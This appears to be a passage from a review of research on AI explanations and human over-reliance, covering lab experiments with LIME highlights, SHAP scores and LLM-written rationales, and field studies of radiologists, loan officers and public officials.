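Many earlier experiments had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with AI 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent.

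In another of these experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with help from statistical models that showed their most important features. People were off by an average of $331,000 when working alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model itself was off by $200,000. When the AI is this much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people copy it will improve the result, even an explanation with no useful content.

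Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Workers received extra pay for high scores, but could not earn it on the reviews by simply copying the AI. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

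About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME scored as most important, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by a person.

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. People who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence figure in any of the three tasks.

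Explanations had opposite effects that the averages don't show. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong and tended to help when it was right. On book reviews, the same kind of highlighting improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference came from which mistakes the AI made. Most of its errors on book reviews were on reviews that people found easy, so participants saw it fail and stopped relying on it. One wrote that they gave up on its advice after it gave two wrong answers. A participant in the beer task, by contrast, made several mistakes and then followed the AI every time. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of people in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent in the LSAT task.

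The AI was equally accurate on beer and book reviews, and the explanations were of the same kind, but when the AI was wrong, explanations had opposite effects in the two cases. The break-even calculation therefore can't treat the loss as a fixed property of a type of explanation.

The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided. One version highlighted the evidence for both answers, in different colours. An adaptive version did so only when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent, and otherwise highlighted evidence for the AI's own answer. With the adaptive version, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve.

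One difficulty with the adaptive version is that the AI was right in most of the cases where the second colour appeared. On each set of 50 reviews, its confidence was below the threshold in 25 cases, which included seven of its eight errors but also 18 right answers. People therefore still had to read the review and decide for themselves.

One of the researchers replaced the AI's highlighted words with a single convincing phrase for each answer. On beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's own, but the new phrases made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. People's ratings were therefore a poor guide to which explanation would help them decide.

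Of the participants who commented after seeing an explanation, 42 per cent mentioned using it in some way, 9 per cent said it helped them skim the text, and only 5 per cent said they used it to judge the AI's reasoning. Help with skimming may be a real benefit because it can save time, but the experiment measured only accuracy. Most adults can do the tasks without training, so the results may not apply to specialists.

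### Opposing effects in one experiment

An explanation that makes no difference on average may have no effect, or several effects that cancel out. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested for opposing effects. Two hundred people sorted items by price with an AI's help, and the researchers varied whether participants also saw which features had influenced each answer.

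The researchers mainly measured how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. They also counted switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

The results suggest that explanations had two opposing effects. They made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer, after controlling for their other attitudes. But those people also considered the AI more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning more right answers.

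Such effects can cancel out. Suppose 100 people start with the right answer and then receive wrong advice from an AI, and 30 of them would switch if they saw no explanation. An explanation helps six of those 30 see the AI's mistake, but it also persuades six of the other 70 that the AI knows better and is responsible for the result. The total is still 30, so an experimenter who counts only switches would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

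Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for changes from wrong to right. In their experiment, the extra trust seemed to make people accept more of the AI's errors but not more of its corrections. In the experiment on moles, by contrast, more persuasive support was associated with larger changes in both directions.

The account is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers assigned explanations to people but did not assign trust or a sense of responsibility. People who followed the AI for other reasons may say afterwards that it seemed competent. A direct test would hold the explanation constant and change only who is responsible for the outcome. The hiring experiment in Romeo and Conti's review did roughly this and found no significant effect on how much people checked.

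### Better results with specialists

Explanations have helped some specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked dermatologists' eye movements as they made diagnoses with AI support. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI that explained its answers than with one that did not.

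*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with a system of this kind, found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their finding that the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. Together, the two dermatology experiments suggest at most a small benefit to accuracy and a more reliable increase in trust.

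Explanations might plausibly help specialists in ways they do not help lay people. The system in the earlier experiment marked regions of the image and gave reasons in words, whereas a Grad-CAM map marks only a location. A marked region with a named sign, such as an irregular border, gives a dermatologist a specific claim to check. Lay readers can look at the same border without knowing how irregular a harmless one may be. Specialist training may also explain why heat maps helped the six Milan radiologists to reject altered advice, although explanations made no significant difference to the radiologists studied by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

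An overall gain of 2.8 points also doesn't show how the specialists used the explanations. They may have caught more of the AI's mistakes, or they may have accepted more of its right answers and a few more of its wrong ones. With an accurate AI, either would raise average accuracy, as the figures for lay people and text show.

### What the pooled results can settle

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of nine articles on explainable AI and found that it improved people's performance on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles and made two comparisons, both for tasks in which people choose between given options.

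| Comparison | Participants | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | Better performance with the AI and explanations |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | Small additional gain from explanations |

The small average gain from adding an explanation to an AI's answer may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that faults in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Experiments with a higher risk tended to report larger gains, so weaker methods may have inflated the average.

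Haag found that the type of explanation had no significant effect on performance across the experiments. Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples but had no category for text rationales, so this does not necessarily conflict with the result that text influenced lay people more than a heat map did. Lay people judging moles were also about as accurate with heat maps or similar images as with the prediction alone.

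The finding also doesn't show that all three types are equally good for a particular task. One experiment may test feature scores on loans and another may test similar examples on skin disease, so differences between tasks and readers can hide a difference between explanations. Haag interprets the results using cognitive fit theory, which says that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. If the theory is right, a counterfactual could be best for one task and a similar case for another, with no type ahead on average.

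Average accuracy is also a weak measure of over-reliance because it depends on how good an AI the experimenters chose. With the gains and losses that Xu and colleagues measured, adding text to a prediction would raise accuracy by about 4 points if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, and lower it by about 1 point if the AI were right half the time. The first result would enter a meta-analysis as a benefit and the second as a harm, although readers would have accepted wrong answers at the same rate in both.

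## What experiments with written reasons found

A language model can write reasons for any answer, including one that somebody else has picked, whereas a method such as Grad-CAM has to compute its heat map from the network it explains, even if the map is a poor guide. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions with two possible answers each and asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was right, including the wrong one. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph in all 24 cases. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

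Language models also tend to give reasons without being asked. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because developers tune the models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed answers.

### Reasons and the computation behind them

The researchers had supplied the answers, so ChatGPT's paragraphs could not describe any reasoning of its own that had produced them. In ordinary use the model picks the answer itself. But Lane, Boussioux and colleagues point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 working paper, that the same process generates both the answer and the reasons. The model adds one likely word after another, and nothing in that process requires the reasons to describe how it computed the answer.

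Some recent experiments give indirect evidence that a model's reasons can change while its answer stays the same. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for predictions about 58 school students and 58 adults from a census. They repeated each request with instructions to explain the prediction neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The language became more forceful, but the prediction stayed the same in 55 of the student cases and 56 of the census cases. Forceful wording therefore doesn't show that the model had strong evidence.

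Asking a model to reason step by step does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain each step. In the example they print, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis first and then the supporting findings. A language model writes in order, so the steps written after the diagnosis can't have produced it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found explanations to be unfaithful to a model's decision, and so of little help in checking its reasoning.

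An unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a sound argument supports an answer however the model arrived at it. Kim and colleagues treat explanations as accounts of why an answer is correct. A reader who can judge the argument doesn't need to know what happened inside the model, but a developer looking for a fault does, and so does a loan applicant who asks for the real reason for a refusal.

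Language models can also put another model's feature scores into words. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* illustrates one such system with the sentence "a second floor increases the predicted house price by $16,000". One model predicts the price, SHAP computes the scores, and a language model turns them into prose. Marusich and colleagues describe a system of this kind, Explingo, in which a second language model grades the prose for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

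Anyone can check this prose by comparing the $16,000 in the text with the SHAP score, whereas a model's justification of its own answer has no such score to check against. But even an accurate sentence has the same limits as the score. The owner of a bungalow may read it as a forecast of how much building a second floor would add to the price, which SHAP does not compute.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

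Kim and colleagues showed their ChatGPT paragraphs to 308 American adults and attributed them to a fictional model called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant answered eight questions. Theta answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources.

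| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When answers came without reasons, people agreed more with wrong ones than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's first guess is wrong.

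Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, participants said they would ask a follow-up question in 71 per cent of the cases where Theta was right and 65 per cent of those where it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28 per cent. Participants gave slightly more correct answers overall with explanations, because the gain when Theta was right was larger than the loss when it was wrong, but the test was unusual in that the AI was wrong half the time.

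Marusich and colleagues used a more accurate AI and found no gain. They assigned 320 online participants to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All participants saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70 per cent of cases. Three quarters also saw a rationale at one of the three levels of persuasiveness. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

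The researchers had preregistered their expectation that more persuasive rationales would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Rationales had no significant effect on accuracy. They did affect reliance, but only the neutral ones raised it significantly above the level for the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones seemed to have less effect, possibly because their exaggerated language put people off. These results are somewhat reassuring about crude persuasion, but they give reason to worry about ordinary prose, because the neutral rationales most resemble what a company would put in its product.

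People can follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100. Someone who starts following three more of its right predictions and three more of its wrong ones gains three correct answers and loses three. The increase is about 4 per cent of the right predictions but 10 per cent of the wrong ones. So if an AI is usually right, and reliance on it rises while accuracy stays level, reliance must have risen more steeply where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues saw this pattern when they separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, but that analysis was exploratory, not preregistered.

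About 23 per cent of participants who saw persuasive rationales were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31 per cent of those who saw a neutral rationale or none. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

In both experiments, online workers made decisions that did not affect them or anyone else. Lane, Boussioux and their colleagues ran theirs within a real competition, the 2024 health equity challenge held by MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In their experiment, 228 people screened 48 of the proposals submitted to the challenge, making 3,002 decisions. Of these screeners, 72 were experts with ties to MIT Solve and 156 were volunteers from its wider community.

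Their task was the first stage of selection, in which a screener decides whether a proposal meets a minimum standard. Some criteria were objective, meaning that a screener could settle them from facts in the application. Others were matters of judgement, such as quality. The researchers compared three conditions:

- *No AI:* the screener read the proposal and decided.
- *Bare recommendation:* GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal and named the criteria it failed.
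- *Recommendation with reasons:* GPT-4 also wrote a rationale.

According to *The Narrative AI Advantage*, screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners who saw its reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. Experts and community screeners responded alike, but in the skin-disease experiment, text seemed to persuade lay people more than physicians.

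The team's reading of this result has changed. In 2024 it presented the finding mainly as a lesson about a new skill, "AI interaction expertise", while warning that reasons could lead screeners to accept recommendations uncritically. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for managers from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, was more enthusiastic, calling the version with reasons "particularly effective" because screeners followed it more often. That conclusion assumes the advice was good. The 2024 paper stresses that creative work has no single correct assessment, and its abstract reports how often people followed GPT-4 but not whether they made better decisions.

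By the following year, the team had measured decision quality and given the paper a less optimistic title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions. A later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The two versions differ on whether people given reasons did better than people without AI, but both found that the reasons did not help.

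To explain the compliance, the 2025 paper reports that screeners were more likely to go along with GPT-4 when its text was persuasive and when its comments on different criteria were consistent with one another. Comments that one model writes together tend to agree whether or not the assessment is right, so their consistency is weaker evidence than agreement among several people who assessed the criteria independently. According to the later version, screeners read the text instead of checking the proposal themselves, so they made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person notices a bad recommendation and rejects it.

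The extra compliance mainly affected rejections. Wright reports that reasons substantially increased wrong rejections, in which screeners failed proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same version, adds that screeners let through fewer proposals that the panel would have failed. One kind of error partly replaced the other, which helps explain how people could follow more advice without deciding better.

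Wrong rejections are the more serious error at this stage. A weak proposal that gets through will face another round of review, but nobody looks again at a rejected one. The organisers also never find out how a rejected venture would have done, so they can't learn from experience that the AI's rejections are unreliable. According to the 2025 paper, written reasons may have led to more rejections of unconventional proposals with high potential.

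The measure of quality is also limited. According to Okoone, the panel had four members, and because the criterion was subjective, four other experts might have disagreed with them. A "wrong" rejection here is one that differed from the panel's view, and the rejected proposal might still have failed as a venture.

### Well-written accounts of a bad forecast

If fluent reasons can mislead, rating their quality will not show whether they help. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), using language models' written explanations of SHAP scores. A model forecast one household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained the SHAP scores for 60 weeks. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

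The readers were the same two language models, standing in for people. They made 2,730 judgements across five tasks, and the written accounts did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of them. One task was to estimate how far off a forecast had been. The readers were right 41.7 per cent of the time when they had the SHAP scores and figures on the forecasting model's general accuracy, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the written account.

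Another experiment included a placebo, an account written for a different week. Readers were right in 45.0 per cent of cases without an account, 47.9 per cent with the real one and 45.8 per cent with the placebo, but the differences were not significant. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. However, the rise was small, and for the placebo it just missed statistical significance. In the error-estimation task, adding the account to the scores and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence.

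The effect was clearest when the researchers falsified the data to make past consumption look low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, so the forecasts no longer matched real use. The SHAP scores correctly described what the model did with the false figures, and the language models explained those scores without noting any problem. Readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable.

| Forecasts | Called reliable without the account | Called reliable with the account |
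|---|---|---|
| From genuine data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| From altered data | 70.0% | 85.0% |

Readers caught 30 per cent of the bad forecasts without the written account and 15 per cent with it. Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a loss of the ability to flag unreliable forecasts. Their figures also fit a simpler description, in which the account made readers more trusting of all forecasts but no worse at telling good from bad. This seems to be what happened, because they estimate that the account roughly tripled the odds of a reader answering "reliable", for good and bad forecasts alike. Readers miss just as many errors under either description, but if they have only become more trusting, a warning that made them more suspicious in general might undo much of the harm.

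It is uncertain how far this applies to people. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations. Some models' rankings were moderately similar to people's, but people disagreed with one another significantly more than the models did. Two models may therefore give more uniform results than a group of human readers would. This evidence is only indirect, because the study compared ratings and the electricity experiment involved decisions.

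### When there is something to check

Sources had a better effect than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Participants who opened a link gave the correct answer 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for those who had links and ignored them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

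The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but links from language models aren't always. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Invented or irrelevant links might therefore increase trust in a wrong answer among the many people who never open them.

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7 per cent of cases when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed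 from the others in other ways, but 19 participants wrote that contradictions had led them to disagree. A better model may produce fewer of these clues when it is wrong.

The radiology experiment produced the most favourable result for written reasons. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

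| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer, a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer, and the figure of 30.4 per cent for step-by-step reasons is based on only four GPT-4 errors.

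Part of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for steps also changed its answers, and it got one more of the 20 cases right than in the short format, which raised its accuracy by five percentage points. The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. It was not significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, although that left out the cases where the format might have mattered most. Radiologists also seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning, since they followed right diagnoses 94.0 per cent of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8 per cent when it was right.

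The list of five diagnoses did badly for a different reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of other diagnoses. GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases, but the radiologists often chose the first one.

Written reasons helped here and on the LSAT questions. In both experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would tend to improve their results. They also had the relevant evidence in front of them, either the argument in the question or a scan where they could look for a mass mentioned in the text.

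Readers of the rationales about students and incomes could verify less of what they read. They could confirm from the table that a student had never failed a class, but not that this outweighed the student's other circumstances, and a student with every advantage may still fail. The same difference appears within the MIT Solve experiment. Reasons did not increase compliance on objective criteria, where a screener could look up the disputed fact in the application, but increased it by 12 points on subjective criteria, where there was no such fact to look up. Screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, especially when they saw its reasons. They may have found errors by checking, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support.

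## How organisations turn over-reliance into routine

Experiments on over-reliance usually end once participants have answered the last question, but loan officers and radiologists use the same AI system day after day. Their managers chose the system, and their schedules may depend on it saving time. These conditions could turn occasional deference into routine, even if nobody decided that staff should stop checking the system's output.

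In a made-up example, a bank buys a credit model because the vendor calls it "explainable". Each recommendation comes with a list of SHAP scores, so managers assume that loan officers will catch the model's mistakes, and they raise the daily target from 20 applications to 40. That leaves 12 minutes for each. Agreeing with the model takes one click, while overruling it requires a form that takes five minutes. An officer who disagrees with the model eight times a day would spend 40 minutes on forms, enough time for three more applications. When a borrower defaults, the officer has to explain the decision only if they overruled the model. When the model wrongly recommends refusing a loan and the officer agrees, the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid.

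Every step in this story is plausible, but the evidence for the steps is uneven.

| Step | Direct evidence | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of an "explainable" tool | None from the field studies below | That the label leads managers to check less |
| Time targets | Time pressure and fatigue affect how staff use AI | That they increase over-reliance in particular |
| Extra work to record an override | None from the field studies below | That the work discourages justified overrides |
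| Blame for departing from the AI | Staff feel personally responsible for decisions | That this makes them follow the AI |
| Missing feedback | Outcomes are often unknown or arrive late | That staff defer more as a result |

Few studies have tested explanations in live organisations. The MIT Solve experiment is an exception, since its screeners worked on a real competition. Most other field studies examined AI tools that gave no explanations, so they can show how working conditions affect reliance but not what an explanation would add.

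### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching them diagnose over 1,000 cases. Three departments each had an AI tool that had good published results but didn't explain its answers. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, which disagreed with them in most of the cases the researchers saw.

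| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material to check against | Many CT images with adjustable contrast, plus older scans | Mammograms, older images and health records | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | Strong pressure to work quickly | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
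| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept the first answer |

The lung radiologists treated an AI mark as a claim to investigate. They zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared older scans. One radiologist who saw three unexpected marks accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "engaged augmentation". It took extra time, but the radiologists thought it was worth it.

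Time pressure was most severe in the breast department, but it led radiologists to ignore the AI. They had seen many false alarms, and one said the tool's results were "not worth my time to evaluate". In the hypothetical bank, officers short of time accept the model's answer because accepting is quickest. The radiologists at Urbanside had already reached their own answer, so keeping it was quickest. The same target might therefore produce over-reliance in an organisation where staff see the AI's answer first and under-reliance in one where they see it last.

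*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) also gives mixed evidence on targets. It uses loan records from a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. Mental fatigue and algorithm aversion (reluctance to use an algorithm's advice) both reduced the profit that officers added beyond the AI's recommendations. Evaluating officers on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approved made their local knowledge more valuable, but also worsened the effects of fatigue and aversion. A tired officer may add less profit because they accept every recommendation or because they overrule the AI for poor reasons, and the profit figure doesn't show which happened.

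Radiologists in Urbanside's lung department did begin to rely on the AI out of habit. When a technical fault stopped its results from loading, one radiologist asked a technician for them, worked on another case while waiting, and then reluctantly wrote the report without them. Another called the tool "mission-critical". When neither the AI nor the radiologist found anything, the radiologist felt reassured and moved on. That reassurance is reasonable if the two tend to miss different nodules, but much less so if both miss the faint ones.

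Lebovitz and colleagues could not say which department was using its AI best, because the hospital lacked full information on patients' later outcomes. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back over an area the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and judged the area benign, agreeing with the AI's result, but only the patient's health over the following years could show whether that was right.

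The researchers also learned that the bone-age software could have produced saliency maps, but the hospital had not installed them. The radiologists wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, and a map might have answered that. One radiologist gave the wrist bones less weight than the fingers because wrist bones vary more. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought a tool that performs well didn't need explanations. Lebovitz and colleagues disagree, but they add that explanations take time to use and that hospitals tend to expect AI to save time.

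That expectation is also why they worry about how organisations buy AI. Vendors promote it as a way to work faster, so managers who buy it on that promise may press staff to spend less time on each case. This is an inference about what managers might do. The purchases they describe don't support the claim about labels either, since Urbanside's lung and breast tools were add-ons to its imaging equipment and gave no explanations.

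### Answering to colleagues

Radiologists also have to justify their decisions to other people. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) draw on ethnographic studies of breast screening and of meetings in which cancer specialists plan a patient's treatment together. They found that staff continually made themselves accountable to one another and to the organisation by acting in ways colleagues could recognise as competent and appropriate.

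They distinguish several kinds of account. A formal account, such as minutes or a written explanation, is much the same whoever reads it. A situated account is fitted to the listener and the moment. If a surgeon asks why a mass looks malignant, a radiologist can point to its edge, notice that the surgeon is not convinced, and bring up last year's image. Often no account is necessary, because trained colleagues can see why somebody did something. A heat map or a list of feature scores is closest to a formal account, because it stays the same for the radiologist, the surgeon and the hospital's lawyer, although they have different questions.

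Procter and colleagues also point out that clinicians will use an AI system's explanation to help account for what they did. This could reduce or increase over-reliance. A radiologist who expects the surgeon's question has a reason to check the red patch beforehand. But if the meeting accepts "the AI marked it here" as a sufficient reason, the radiologist can show the surgeon the patch and defend the decision without having examined the mass. The research describes how staff justify their actions and does not measure how often either effect occurs.

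It is also unclear whether fear of blame makes people follow an AI. At Urbanside, one radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible". Another said that a radiologist worried about an area could not cancel a biopsy just because the AI classified the area as normal. Both treated responsibility as a reason to keep their own judgement. Fear of blame may push people towards the more cautious option, whether or not the AI recommends it. That would make staff more likely to accept a false alarm and less likely to accept a false all-clear. Yet the breast radiologists dismissed many of the AI's alarms, so even this weaker claim needs testing.

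The effect of requiring staff to record overrides is no better understood. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of checking suggests that people overrule an AI less often when doing so takes more effort. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest instead that staff who must explain why they overruled an AI might examine its results more closely. An organisation could avoid part of the problem by asking for a reason in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing with the AI takes as much work as overruling it.

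### Pay and unread explanations

An organisation may supply explanations that its staff would rather not read. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80 per cent chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when given the option.

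In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid. They were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so a general dislike of extra reading can't explain it. Chan interprets the behaviour as wilful ignorance, in which people who profit from a recommendation prefer not to learn that it may be discriminatory.

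Participants who learned from the explanations that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it. These overrides differ from error recovery because participants were rejecting how the AI made its recommendation, which may still have been the more profitable choice.

Pay explains only part of the low demand, since more than half of the participants declined the explanation and that share differed by only 10 points between pay schemes. A second experiment suggests another cause. Participants saw a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

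This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was probably too harsh if the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap. Instead, the price they offered for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researcher led them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. Staff who have information the AI lacks are in the best position to correct it, but they may still fail to see how an explanation could help them.

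The experiment used real money, but its participants had no manager, colleagues or career at the lender. A bank could check whether its own officers behave this way by counting how often they open the explanation and comparing the counts across branches with different bonus schemes.

### Officials who do not simply defer

Research on government gives some reason to doubt that staff come to defer to algorithms at all. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias by this measure.

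In their second experiment, they did find what they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. This was the bias against teachers with Moroccan-sounding names that Romeo and Conti's review discussed as confirmation bias. It was about equally strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not find selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, an organisation's recent history can change how its staff use an AI. However, the researchers did not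 vary this and can't rule out that other differences between officials and citizens explain the result.

Because the comparison was with a human expert, the result shows only that people did not give the algorithm special treatment. People who follow bad advice from either source will still make the wrong decision.

In two further studies, officials did not usually defer blindly to algorithmic advice. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public servants who worked with algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. People may not notice or admit that they defer, so interviews probably underestimate deference. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) avoids that problem with an experiment in which Dutch police officers saw recommendations from a mock crime-prediction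 system. They trusted and followed advice that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust.

Selective agreement can be hard for an organisation to detect. Suppose officials receive 100 low scores for people in each of two groups, and overrule 30 in one group and 10 in the other. The overall override rate is 20 per cent, which looks like evidence of active human review. If the scores were equally unreliable for both groups, the review has added a bias that was not in the scores.

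### Required oversight as a source of legitimacy

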